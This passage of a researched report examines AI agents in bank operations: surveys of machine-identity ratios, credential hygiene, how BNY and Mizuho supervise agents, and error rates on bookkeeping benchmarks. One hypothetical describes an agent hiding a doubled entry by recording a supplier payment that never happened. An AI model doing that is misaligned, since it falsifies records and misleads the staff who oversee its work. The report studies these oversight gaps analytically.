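Until 2026, these ratios probably included few AI agents. Parsons wrote that the figure of 96 came "before we even consider agentic AI". But Palo Alto Networks reports that its figure of 109 includes 79 AI agent identities per human, which would make agents nearly three quarters of the total.

This is hard to believe as a count. Subtracting the 79 agents leaves only 30 machine identities for each person, compared with 82 of all kinds a year earlier. Unless most of those 82 were already agents, companies would have had to remove many of their service accounts, keys and certificates in a year when most security staff reported growth.

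The same respondents expect the number of human identities to grow by 56% over the next 12 months. Hardly any company hires that fast. Either many respondents were guessing, or "human identities" covers many more logins than there are employees, in which case the ratio doesn't measure machine identities per employee.

Outside estimates of the number of agents are also far lower. The market research firm IDC (2025) projects more than a billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million in 2025 and, at a steady growth rate, about 63 million in 2026. If the 2,930 organisations in the Palo Alto survey averaged only 1,000 employees, with 79 agents for each employee, they alone would have 231 million. IDC's figure comes from a model too, and an average of companies' ratios doesn't scale up exactly like this, but the gap is very wide. According to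 IDC data in AWS's *The agentic AI opportunity for ISVs*, half of organisations have ten or more agents in production. That figure is for the whole organisation rather than for each employee, and it probably counts types of agent.

A loose definition of "AI agent" may explain much of the difference. In the Palo Alto survey, 99% of organisations use AI agents, and the report counts tools that summarise meetings as agents. If respondents counted every built-in assistant that an employee can open, they could quickly reach large numbers, but such assistants have little in common with a fleet that repairs payments. Even if the figure of 79 is accurate, it would cover agent identities across all departments, not running instances in the back office.

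The opinion article *When agents outnumber accountants* (Ung, 2026) gives a literal ratio of agents to people, but only as a forecast. Ung would not be surprised to see accounting firms with 40 agents per person in the near future.

### What financial firms report about their agents

Surveys about agents are closer to the question, though their results also vary with the wording. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure use of cloud computing and AI, surveyed 340 people in the financial sector for *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026*. The final version, published on 8 June 2026, replaced a draft that was already in use. *When Your AI Agents are Making Decisions Within Today's Security Framework*, a white paper from the survey's sponsor, Anjuna, reports that 41% of respondents either had confirmed an AI-related security incident or were unsure whether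 they had had one. In the draft, this group was split almost evenly between the two answers.

So about a fifth of these respondents could not tell. They are arguably more worrying than the firms that confirmed an incident, because those firms at least found it. The 41% is also uncertain, because a sample of 340 would have a sampling error of about five percentage points even if the alliance had picked respondents at random. In April the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) had published another survey, with a different question and sample, in which 65% reported incidents involving AI agents in the past year.

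Estimates of how many financial firms use agents depend on what counts as use. Ory, which sells login software, sponsored a survey in which 29.7% of financial firms had agents in production and another 64.8% had limited deployments or pilots. The percentages Ory publishes for finance would fit a sample of only 37 firms. If so, a difference between 30% and 40% would mean little. Parsons adds that 45% of financial organisations admit to having unsanctioned agents outside their formal controls. Such a firm would understate its total even if it answered carefully.

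The training organisation SANS found that nearly four in ten organisations across industries require a person to approve agents' actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. The figure doesn't distinguish between approving every payment and approving a few large ones, which involves much less supervision.

### How well companies look after the credentials

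SANS is a more independent source than the identity vendors. Vendors sponsored its survey, but *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) states that they had no role in the design, data collection or analysis. About 85% of the more than 500 security professionals surveyed were in the United States, and the largest group worked at organisations with 100 to 1,000 employees, so the results may not apply to a global bank.

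In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), 76% of organisations report growth in machine identities, and 73% are deploying agents or other automations that need credentials. No single control over these, such as approvals, audit trails or sandboxing (running a program where it can do little damage), is used by more than 40% of organisations.

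The survey also asked about rotation, which means replacing a key or password with a new one so that a stolen or forgotten copy stops working. SANS's headline finding is that 92% of organisations fail to rotate most of their machine credentials every 90 days, but its more detailed answers don't quite support that. Only 8% rotate more than three quarters of their credentials that often, 59% rotate fewer than half, and 15% don't know. The remaining 18% or so rotate between half and three quarters, so they also rotate most of their credentials. The share that fails is therefore nearer 60–75%, which is still poor.

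Companies fear that changing a service account's password will break the account, because a program they have forgotten about may still be using the old one. In a payment centre, such a program might stop overnight and leave the morning staff with a queue of unsent payments. Leaving a credential alone can therefore seem safer, especially if nobody knows what it is for.

### How a high ratio could weaken oversight

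One danger is that a credential may have no owner. If an employee sets up an agent that repairs payments, then moves to another bank, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong correspondent, the people who notice have nobody to ask what it is allowed to do or what else depends on it. More credentials per employee make owners harder to track, especially in finance, where staff often create service accounts and keys for temporary projects and then forget them, according to Palo Alto Networks' *A practical guide to AI-ready machine identity governance in finance* (2026).

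Some vendors measure the share of identities that have no owner. Silverfort found no owner for 40% of machine identities in the cloud. Veza later found that 8% of identities were orphaned, but its data included human identities, so the two figures describe different populations. This share is more useful to a bank than the total number of identities. If a bank of 48,100 people had 17 machine identities per employee and 40% had no owner, about 330,000 would be ownerless. The same bank could have 96 per employee and no ownerless identities if each were assigned to somebody.

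Another danger is access that nobody withdraws. If a bank replaces its payment agent with a new version but leaves the old one's login working, a thief or a forgotten copy of the old agent could still send payments. Veza (2025) found that 38% of accounts were dormant. Cabra reports that 7.5% of machine identities in the cloud were between five and ten years old. Age alone is weak evidence of a problem, because a program may still be using the old credential for useful work. Dormancy is better evidence, although some accounts are deliberately kept idle for emergencies.

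The ratio matters most in reviews of access rights, in which someone goes through a list of accounts and decides whether each still needs its permissions. At one minute each, 4.6 million identities would take 77,000 hours, or a full year's work for about 47 people. A manager who has to review a share of that list alongside other work will probably approve whole pages at once, leaving the bank with a record of a completed review even though nobody looked at most of the accounts.

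Infosecurity Magazine likewise reports SANS's warning that manual reviews don't scale to large numbers of machine identities. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, found that 34% of organisations regularly rotate or audit machine identities. This figure comes closest to measuring unfinished reviews, but it combines rotation with auditing and doesn't show whether the reviews that were started were finished. The workload also depends on more than the number of identities. If 10,000 certificates follow the same rule, a reviewer can check the rule once and use software to look for exceptions.

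Companies' confidence is a poor guide to how well they secure machine identities. In a survey by the security company SpyCloud (2026), 95% of organisations believed they could see where their AI and machine identities were exposed, but only 36% were monitoring them. In a Palo Alto Networks survey, 91% of respondents believed they could rapidly contain a compromised agent, but only 41% included revoking tokens, keys or certificates in their incident procedures.

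None of these surveys tests whether companies with higher ratios control their agents worse. They could even control them better. The example bank has twelve agent identities, 600 running copies, 88 other credentials and five supervisors. If it gave every copy its own identity, it would go from 20 machine identities per supervisor to 138. The agents would be doing the same work and the bank could now tell which copy did what, but anyone judging by the ratio would conclude that oversight had become seven times harder.

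The surveys also concern who can log in, which doesn't show whether the work is correct. The agent that records 3 April as 4 March could have a named owner, a new key every week and no more access than it needs, and still get 300 invoices a day wrong.

### Ratios that would tell a supervisor more

A supervisor needs numbers that change when oversight declines. Three candidates are the running instances per accountable person, the items per reviewer hour and the share of output that people check. The invented processing centre, with 1,000 instances and 400,000 records a day, can illustrate them. Its agents escalate 8,000 records, and reviewers also open a random sample of 3,000 finished ones. Reviewing both groups takes 66 people. Suppose that five managers are accountable for the agents and that the centre belongs to the bank with 48,100 employees.

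The bank might save money by halving the number of reviewers for the same items. Or it might let the agents finish more doubtful records themselves, escalating half as many, and cut the reviewers from 66 to 40.

| | 66 reviewers | 33 reviewers, same items | 40 reviewers, half the escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine identities per employee, whole bank | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Running instances per accountable manager | 200 | 200 | 200 |
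| Items per reviewer hour | 22 | 44 | 23 |
| Share of output that a person sees | 2.75% | 2.75% | 1.75% |

Both changes weaken the review without affecting the identity ratio. Halving the number of reviewers cuts the time spent on each item from about 160 seconds to 80. With fewer escalations, reviewers work at almost the same pace as before, but people see 4,000 fewer records a day, all of which the agents used to escalate as doubtful. A bank that tracked only one of the two lower rows would miss one of these changes.

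The number of running instances per accountable manager stays at 200 throughout and is the weakest of the three. Like the fan-out, it is a poor measure of workload, but it is more useful for checking whether managers can answer for their agents. If four of the five managers left and the bank didn't replace them, the number would rise to 1,000, and the remaining manager might not know what all those agents were allowed to do. It should be reported with the number of records per manager, which in this centre is about 10,700 an hour. That is roughly how many records could go wrong under one manager if a fault hit every instance and took an hour to stop.

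Only the 3,000 sampled records, or 0.75% of the total, can reveal mistakes that the agents did not flag as uncertain. The bank should therefore calculate this share separately from the overall share of output checked, and do so for each group of records it samples.

A bank could get all of these numbers from the software that distributes the work and records the reviews. It would not need a complete list of its machine identities, which very few organisations have.

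## What BNY and Mizuho report about handing processing work to agents

BNY and Mizuho have described in more detail than most banks how they hand clerks' work to agents. BNY, the American custody bank, has about 140 "digital employees", each with its own login and a human supervisor. Mizuho, Japan's third-largest lender, expects AI to take over the work of about 5,000 clerks and has listed about 3,000 kinds of agent.

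### What BNY calls a digital employee

BNY started with two agent designs, one to fix weaknesses in software code and one to validate payment instructions. Bousquette (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* that the bank took three months to create both. Each can run as a few dozen instances. BNY assigns every instance to a single team so that none can access information from across the company. The instances log in to the same programs staff use and can pass their work to a human manager for approval.

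In June 2025, BNY had "dozens" of digital employees. It had more than 100 by October, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*, and 134 in early 2026, according to Picker and Shah's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*. Growth then slowed, since Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026) still put the number at "over 140" in August.

These totals probably count copies assigned to teams. Two designs with a few dozen copies each would account for the "dozens" reported in June 2025. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* gives a total of 70, and the total passed 130 less than a year later. If the totals do count copies, a digital employee would be closest to an agent identity, with one login, one team and one supervisor. Neither Bousquette nor Forrester reports how many payments a digital employee can work on at once.

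Microsoft, which supplies BNY with cloud computing and office software, described the bank's digital employees more fully in a case study that PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) dates to May. Each digital employee is a "super agent" built from several agents. It has an avatar and an employee number in the company directory, and its supervisor assigns its tasks and reviews its output. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, has described the human manager's duties as training, quality control and something like a performance review. Picker and Shah wrote that the digital employees don't have names, but Vince has called one Payment Pete.

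BNY had 134 digital employees and 48,100 people, or about 360 people for each digital employee. Rachel Lewis, the head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people. So BNY does not yet have a few people responsible for a huge fleet, although one digital employee may process far more payments than one clerk.

BNY's staff has shrunk from about 53,400 in 2023, but the finance chief, Dermot McDonogh, told analysts that this was "not really anything to do with AI yet". His explanation fits the small number of digital employees. It would be harder to reconcile with large labour savings, unless the bank has used them to process more work with the same people.

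### How one of them repairs an address

BNY's payments staff used to fix thousands of payments a day by hand because of missing country codes, malformed addresses or garbled routing details. The bank first tried scripted software robots, but its mix of mainframes, web pages and newer systems kept breaking the scripts. Lewis told Microsoft that maintaining the robots amounted to a second job for the staff.

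In the spring of 2025, Lewis's team and BNY's engineers built a digital employee to work only on addresses. Suppose a payment is meant for a supplier in "York" and the country code is missing. The digital employee reads the supplier's address and sends it to a mapping service to help determine whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

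BNY deliberately kept the task this narrow. Microsoft says it did so because a narrow task is easier to trust and audit, which matters at a bank where one misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

The mapping service is useful because it doesn't tend to make the same errors as the model, so it can help catch the model's mistakes. But it needs more than the name of a town. If the agent drops the postcode when it reads the address, the service finds three places called York and can't determine which is correct.

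The human review is a form of maker-checker, with the agent as the maker. The answer on the reviewer's screen, "York, United Kingdom", looks normal. The reviewer has to open the original order and see that the postcode is Australian to notice the error.

### Thirty seconds and 80%

Lewis now sees payment validations finish in under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes. Open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%, a figure PYMNTS still reported in October 2026.

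It isn't clear whether the 30 seconds include the human review, which greatly affects how much the bank saves. If there were 3,000 such payments a day, at five and a half minutes each they would take 275 hours, or about 37 clerks working 7.5 hours. If the 30 seconds exclude review and a reviewer then spends a minute on each payment, the bank needs about seven people. If they include it, three or four people are enough, but each has less than half a minute per payment to decide whether this is the right York.

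The 80% is a fall in open investigations, which can happen even if just as many payments go wrong. If 100 investigations start every day and each takes five days, 500 are open at any time. If staff learn to close them in one day, only 100 are open, which is 80% fewer.

Microsoft describes another digital employee that could have had this effect, one that handles clients' questions about payments. When a fund manager in Hong Kong writes at two in the morning, New York time, to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, the digital employee reads the message, judges its urgency, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to review. Clients who used to wait days for an answer now get one the same day.

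The drop in investigations may have a third cause. Some of the people who used to repair payments now look for patterns in bad data and compare clients on the quality of the data they send. If a client responds by filling in its country codes, investigations will fall even if the agent does nothing. The whole drop is good for BNY's customers, but only part of it would be evidence that the agent repairs addresses accurately.

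### Reviewers who sent back correct work

The payments agent's team noticed that reviewers were sending back some of the agent's work. Microsoft says the reviewers were following habits from the way people used to do the job, and that the work was not wrong. The team responded as it would with a new hire, through "coaching, recalibration, retraining".

Microsoft doesn't make clear whether the agent or the reviewers were retrained. If it was the agent, it may have learned to present answers the way reviewers expect, which is harmless. Retraining the reviewers is riskier, because some old habits have a reason. A reviewer who phones a client before changing a supplier's country may be wasting time, or may remember that the supplier moved last year. The clerk in Suchman's study who noticed an odd tax figure was also doing something the written procedure didn't include.

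The effect of such coaching is hard to judge from the number of rejections alone. In an invented example, the agent repairs 1,000 payments and gets ten wrong. At first the reviewers catch all ten but also reject 40 correct ones. The team then persuades the reviewers to trust the agent more.

| Out of 1,000 repaired payments | Before coaching | After coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but sent back | 40 | 0 |
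| Wrong, and sent back | 10 | 6 |
| All sent back | 50 | 6 |
| Wrong, but approved | 0 | 4 |

Four payments now go out with the wrong address, even though the 88% fall in rejections looks like a great success. The coaching might also have worked perfectly and left ten rejections, all justified. To tell these cases apart, the bank would need someone outside the team to recheck a sample of approved and rejected payments without knowing what the reviewer decided.

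BNY's supervisors have a live dashboard that shows the volume processed, the time taken, missed transactions and approval outcomes. A wrong address that a reviewer approves would look good on all four measures, because it counts as a processed and approved transaction that probably took a few seconds. To reflect such errors, the bank could add the share of approved repairs that later lead to an investigation. It already tracks investigations, so it would mostly need to link each one to the digital employee that handled the payment.

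### Sixteen steps before launch

BNY puts each proposed agent through sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and model risk evaluations before deploying it. Michael Demissie, the bank's head of applied AI, told Forrester that every action of a digital employee is "fully auditable" and that the bank logs the rationale.

The sixteen steps control what an agent may do when it starts. They help less with faults that appear later, such as the Anthropic bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. BNY runs its agents on Eliza, an internal platform that offers models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. Changing the model could alter how an agent reads an address, even if its task, login and supervisor stay the same. Microsoft's case study does not cover whether an agent must repeat any of the steps after such a change.

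The review boards may also get busier. BNY is exploring a tool that would let any employee record a workflow, have Eliza map it and flag inefficiencies, and get draft instructions for a new digital worker. This takes about an hour, down from weeks. If ten times as many proposals arrive, the bank will have to hire more reviewers, let proposals wait or review each one less closely.

BNY's personnel department is developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding whether a job needs an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. It is meant to include scorecards and a structured "offboarding" when a better version replaces a digital employee. The offboarding could be the most useful part if it means that somebody revokes the old version's login.

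### Mizuho's plan for 5,000 clerical jobs

Early in 2026, Mizuho announced that AI would replace work equal to about 5,000 of its roughly 15,000 clerical positions in Japan over ten years. FStech's *Mizuho to replace 5,000 administrative roles with AI*, citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reports that the work is mainly document checks and data entry at centres that handle account openings, remittances and customer information. The bank will spend up to ¥100 billion (about $640 million) on AI systems over the three years to fiscal 2028. That would be $128,000 for each of the 5,000 positions, though some of the money probably pays for AI elsewhere in the group.

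Mizuho cut about 10,000 clerical jobs over the past decade through earlier digitalisation. It expects to lose clerical jobs at half that rate with AI.

The Star's *Mizuho plans to replace 5,000 clerical jobs with AI in 10 years* quotes the bank as saying, "It is not a headcount reduction." The bank plans to move clerks to other work, such as selling investment products or supporting corporate sales. But the Yomiuri also reported that Mizuho would reach its goal partly through natural attrition and reduced hiring. The bank can therefore move its current clerks to other jobs and still end up with fewer employees.

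By October, Mizuho also planned to retrain sales and clerical staff as AI developers. It would select them gradually from its 50,000 employees, reaching several thousand in ten years (오, 2026). The source, *"AI가 기업 인력운용도 바꿔"...미즈호FG, 영업·사무직 AI 개발로 전환*, is a Korean report that cites the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei.

Where the bank reassigns its clerks affects how well it can oversee the agents. Someone who has processed remittances for 15 years knows which forms customers tend to fill in wrongly, and could build that knowledge into an agent or the checks on it. If most of these clerks move to sales and few new ones join, the bank may struggle to find anyone in 2036 who has done the work by hand.

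### Three thousand kinds of agent

By the end of June 2026, Mizuho had listed about 3,000 kinds of AI agent, including those still on trial, and the number could grow to tens of thousands. Tatsuto Fujii, the bank's chief AI officer, gave these figures in Nikkei Business' *「Dify」を導入した〈みずほ〉の変革 業務部門主導のAIエージェントづくりをめざす*, an article promoting the work of Mizuho's supplier NTT Data. A heading in the article describes the 3,000 as under consideration, so the figure is better understood as a count of ideas and trials than of agents in regular use.

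Other figures suggest that much less is running. DeveloperZine's *約3000のAIエージェント、業務部門への100名規模のアサイン* reports that Mizuho's 60-person in-house development lab is working on about 45 agents and related products, nearly all in one-week cycles. Only 40 to 50 employees were using Dify, which lets staff build agents without writing code, though the bank expects thousands to use it eventually.

Mizuho wants its business units to build agents because they know the work, but it expects inconsistencies if each unit works alone. For example, two branches might each build an agent to read remittance forms, and one agent might leave an unclear field blank while the other fills in the most likely value. To prevent this, the bank uses an "agent factory", a shared platform with standard templates that supports agents through development, testing and later improvement. The factory has included Dify since May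 2026. About 1,900 employees have also volunteered as "AI coaches" to help their colleagues.

A template saves each unit from solving the same problem again, and the bank can test it once for everybody. But a fault in the template can spread to many agents. A template that reads dates with the month first could put the same error into 200 agents, and their owners would have no reason to compare results.

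It is unclear how Mizuho tells its agents apart. DeveloperZine describes the bank as identifying about 3,000 agents, using a Japanese verb that can mean distinguishing them from one another but could also refer to entries in a list. The bank's tools would each do part of the job. Dify makes an agent's steps visible, which NTT Data says makes it easy to trace what information led to a result. DeveloperZine's *みずほFG、みんなの銀行がAIガバナンス強化にKongを採用 LLMやエージェントの通信をゲートウェイで制御* reports that Mizuho has also adopted a gateway from the software company Kong to control the traffic of models and agents. A gateway is a checkpoint where the bank can record or block requests, but if several agents use the same credential, the gateway can't distinguish their requests. In an event programme, Anthropic describes Mizuho's agent platform as built for financial-grade governance and auditability, but this describes an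 aim more than a method.

### Few supervised identities or many home-made agents

If a payment goes to the wrong city, BNY can look up which login repaired it, which team that digital employee belongs to and who supervises it. This traceability is the main advantage of treating agents as employees. Confining each copy to one team also limits what a faulty or hijacked copy can reach. Not every bank has taken this approach. JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, told Bousquette that "digital employee" was a helpful way to think about AI tools, but that the bank would have to decide case by case how much access to give an agent.

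Splitting the copies among teams makes a shared error harder to see. Suppose 30 teams each have a copy of the payments agent, and each supervisor finds two wrong addresses a week, which looks like ordinary carelessness. Only someone who compares the reports will see 60 errors a week, all involving the same kind of address. A login identifies the whole digital employee, not which agent inside it made the mistake, so investigators need more detailed logs to find the cause.

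A named supervisor may not be the person who checks the work, either. Nobody in charge of thousands of people has time to review the output of nine digital employees, so Lewis must rely on more junior reviewers. The directory shows who is accountable for an agent, but not whether anyone with enough time is checking its work.

Mizuho's approach puts agents close to people who can recognize a correct answer. An agent that does one small task is also easier to test than one that handles a whole payment. But the number of agents makes oversight difficult. If Mizuho put 3,000 kinds of agent through an approval process like BNY's, it would have to complete 48,000 steps. If it spent one day a year reviewing each kind, it would need about 14 full-time reviewers, or about 140 if the list grew to 30,000. A bank of its size can afford that, but only if it knows about every agent and each one still has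 an owner after its builder changes jobs.

BNY and Mizuho are more alike than they look from their agent counts, because they count different things. More than a third of BNY's employees have built their own agent on Eliza, for jobs such as summarising risk reports, according to Forrester. Business Chief's *BNY CEO* puts the number of employees building agents at 20,000 in late 2025. BNY leaves these agents out of its count of 140 digital employees, while Mizuho's list includes agents that help sales staff. A fair comparison would set BNY's 140 beside the Mizuho agents that can change a customer's records, and Mizuho's 3,000 beside all the agents BNY's staff have built.

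### Firms that report larger numbers

No financial firm seems to have published a detailed account of running thousands of AI agent instances in place of clerks. The nearest case is SS&C, which sells software and processing services to financial firms. It has more than 4,000 "digital workers" in its own operations, but it counts AI agents separately and has just over 50 of them. Most of the digital workers are probably scripted robots, since SS&C owns Blue Prism, which makes them.

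An SS&C speaker said at an online event that the 4,000 carry out regulated work every day. When employees began asking for language models, the speaker said, the company judged its governance too weak and found nothing on the market that met its standards. SS&C therefore built a gateway and a "governance ledger", which is meant to record which models did what and when. The company expects that many people will soon be able to create agents, and that somebody will have to vouch for what those agents did.

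Chinese banks report the largest amounts of work done by AI. ICBC's AI digital employees did the equivalent of 55,000 person-years of work in 2025, according to LongPort's *ICBC Releases 2025 "Report Card," Total Assets Exceed RMB 53 Trillion*. China Merchants Bank's chief information officer said in Youth.cn's *Financial majors step up AI-driven strategic overhaul* that the bank had 856 uses for large models, which replaced 15.56 million hours of manual work, equal to more than 8,000 full-time employees. That is about nine employees per use.

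These figures measure work, so they don't show how many agents there are or how many clerks they replaced. If clerks used to check 2% of loan files and software now checks all of them, a bank can count the other 98% as labour saved, even though nobody checked those files before.

*Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Barclays processes 120,000 client emails a day with Claude. This may not require many instances. If each email took one minute, about 83 instances running around the clock could process them all, and at ten minutes each, about 833 could.

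Other banks have announced agents but few results. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs spent six months with Anthropic's engineers developing agents to account for trades and vet new clients. Goldman's chief information officer considered it premature to expect job cuts. At UBS, agents can carry out trades and money transfers once a financial adviser has approved them, Almazora reports. The adviser checks the decision before the agent acts, while BNY's reviewers check the payment after the agent has corrected it. The UBS adviser could therefore miss a typing error in the transfer itself, because it would happen after the approval.

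### What company accounts leave out

The banks and their suppliers provided nearly all of this information. Microsoft sells its products to BNY, and NTT Data helped Mizuho install Dify. Forrester is more independent, but it worked with BNY for months and had the bank speak at its conference. Large banks have good reasons not to invent numbers that investors will read, but they can choose which numbers to release.

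None of these accounts gives an error rate. BNY uses software that reads handwriting to process more than 500,000 cheque images a day. Misreading 0.1% of them would mean more than 500 errors a day, and misreading 1% would mean more than 5,000. Microsoft's report on the service is consistent with either rate.

The accounts don't compare the agents with a similar group of clerks over the same period, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement would have happened anyway. BNY assigns each copy of an agent to one team, so it could have made this comparison by giving the payments agent to half of the teams at first and comparing their error rates with the others' for three months. Mizuho reports that users of one agent, which helps corporate sales staff choose loan programmes, said it saved them 41.8% of their working time on average, and younger staff 52.2%. But these are the users' own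 estimates, and the work is in sales, where a wrong suggestion is easier to catch than a wrong entry in a ledger.

The published accounts report almost no failures. Microsoft describes two problems at BNY, scripted robots that kept breaking and reviewers who rejected good work, and presents the agent favorably in both cases. The accounts mention no wrong payment, no agent that a supervisor had to switch off and no proposal that failed one of the sixteen steps. The number of rejected proposals would be especially useful, and BNY could easily publish it. Outsiders would have some reason to trust the process if the review boards had rejected, say, 40 of the first 200 proposals, but approval of all 200 might mean that the review is little more than a formality.

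## Measured error rates of clerks and agents in data processing

BNY and Mizuho publish no error rates for their agents or for the clerks who previously did the work. The best measurements of human error come from medical research, where a mistyped value can change the result of a trial. Measurements of agent error come mostly from tests on company accounts, many of them fictional. The two sets of figures are hard to compare.

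### How often people get a field wrong

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) collected 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled their results, leaving out a few outliers. The error rate is the number of wrong values divided by the number of values inspected.

| Method | What people do | Pooled error rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
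| Abstraction | Read a patient's record and pick out the values | 6.57% | 0.70–27.84% |
| Optical scanning | Let software read marks or characters on a form | 0.74% | 0.02–3.58% |
| Single entry | One person keys a structured form | 0.29% | 0.04–6.50% |
| Double entry | Two people key it separately, a third resolves differences | 0.14% | 0.04–0.33% |

Double entry only halves the error rate. If two typists each got 0.29% of fields wrong independently, both would be wrong on about 0.0008% of fields, and the measured rate is more than 150 times that. Some of the gap may come from comparing different studies, and the third person can pick the wrong version when the typists disagree. But the gap is also consistent with both typists making the same mistake, such as reading a smudged 1 as a 7.

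Error rates vary widely between teams, even within one project. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports results from double data entry at four sites of the same study. Before corrections, 0.015% of fields had errors at the best site and 2.12% at the worst, over 140 times the rate. The paper reports a final error rate of zero at all four sites, but double entry could only find errors where the two versions differed.

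A bank must convert these figures before using them, because they are error rates per field, while the invented processing centre's rate is per record. If a payment has ten fields and a clerk gets 0.29% of fields wrong, about 2.9% of payments contain an error. The centre's assumed 0.5% is therefore optimistic unless software catches most errors. It often can, because international bank account numbers, unlike a patient's weight, contain check digits that expose most typing errors. However, the medical rates are probably too low, since researchers with high error rates have less reason to publish them. Garza and colleagues also note that the counting method can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

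The choice of row matters even more. Keying a structured payment form is like single entry, but working out whom to pay and how much from an email and a contract is closer to abstraction, where people make about 23 times as many errors. Banks want agents largely for the second kind of work, so it would be unfair to judge an agent reading messy files against the 0.29% error rate of a typist copying a form.

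### How agents score on bookkeeping

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks in ten invented companies. A typical task requires the agent to find and read seven or eight files. Accountants solved each task and wrote an average of about 14 criteria for grading the answer. Another model graded the answers and agreed with the accountants' majority verdict on 97% of criteria.

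Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. It scored 58.6% on data entry, which included posting suppliers' bills, and 59.4% on reconciliation. The designers chose companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly, so these scores don't estimate how an agent would do on an ordinary day. OpenAI has released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, since the test.

Scores for whole tasks are even lower, as they would be for people. On a task with 14 criteria, a person who got each one wrong 0.29% of the time would complete 96% of tasks perfectly. At the 6.57% error rate for abstraction, a person would complete only 39% perfectly. No model in the test fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks, even with eight attempts at each.

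Agents do much better on small, repetitive tasks. In a test by the accounting software company DualEntry, models exceeded 90% accuracy at classifying transactions and writing journal entries but did far worse at closing a month's books, ERP News reported in April 2026. No model scored above 85% overall in the latest round, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (DualEntry, 2026).

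AI models have improved quickly at the simplest work. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) cites a test by Digits, another accounting software company, on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. No general-purpose model categorised even 70% of them correctly. By 2026, Digits conceded that the leading models could match people at this task, which carries some weight because Digits sells a specialised system that competes with those models. Matching people is still a modest standard, since two competent bookkeepers may categorise the same transaction differently.

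The kind of error may matter more than the rate. Typists transpose digits, but agents more often post the right amount to the wrong account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) covers 4,248 runs in which models recorded transactions in digital currencies. The models posted to a wrong account in 2,328 runs and got an amount wrong in 198. In most of the runs with a wrong account, the entry had as many lines as the correct one. Checking that debits equal credits will not catch a swapped account, and neither will searching for unusual amounts.

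Benchek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 74 failures by the three best models. None happened because a model couldn't use the software, and 59% to 79% were reasoning errors, depending on the model. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. At a bank, the equivalent would be sending the right amount to the right account when nobody had the authority to order the payment.

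Models from different developers sometimes made the same mistake. When a new tenant moved in, both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported the floor area in the new lease as the total for the company. A bank that used one of these models to check the other would have seen matching answers and might have missed the error.

An agent's advantage over older software also depends on the job. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) had agents look for faults in the synthetic books and tax filings of Brazilian companies. Each missed fault cost the expected fine, and each false alarm cost 250 reais for the time spent investigating it. In one round, a strong set of fixed rules working from scanned text lost between 108 and 4,937 reais per company, depending on how bad the scans were. The best agent system lost between 5,699 and 6,447 reais.

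In a later round, the rules missed all 15 faults that depended on a delivery stamp with the month written as a word, while the agent found all 15. But a programmer can add a rule for that date format. The cheapest arrangement the researchers measured used a model only to transcribe each page and left the rest to the rules. The researchers call these results exploratory, and one of the later round's validity checks failed. Even so, the results are a reason for a bank to try this division of labour before giving an agent the whole job.

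### An early error in later balances

Most of these tests start the agent afresh on every task, whereas in real bookkeeping each month opens with the previous month's closing balances.

If an agent records a $12,000 customer payment twice in January, the bank balance in the books will be $12,000 too high. If the agent makes no mistakes in February, the balance will still be $12,000 too high at the end of that month. The error does not grow by being carried forward, but it does grow if the agent notices the gap and closes it by recording a supplier payment that never took place. The bank balance is then correct, but the supplier's account is wrong as well as the customer's.

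For its AccountingBench test, the New York research group Penrose gave models a year of financial data from a real software company and compared their books with an accountant's. According to Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later they were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. Carried-forward errors alone would not explain this growth. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, struggled to undo this, and eventually stopped trying.

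The models are from 2025, so the 15% is weak evidence of how a current agent would perform. The test also had no equivalent of a bank's daily reconciliation against outside records, which would expose the doubled $12,000 within a day or so. If the agent misclassified a payment, the error could last much longer, because no outside record shows the right category.

Documents can deteriorate in the same way. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order, which should restore the original ledger. They ran ten such pairs in a row, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields of work.

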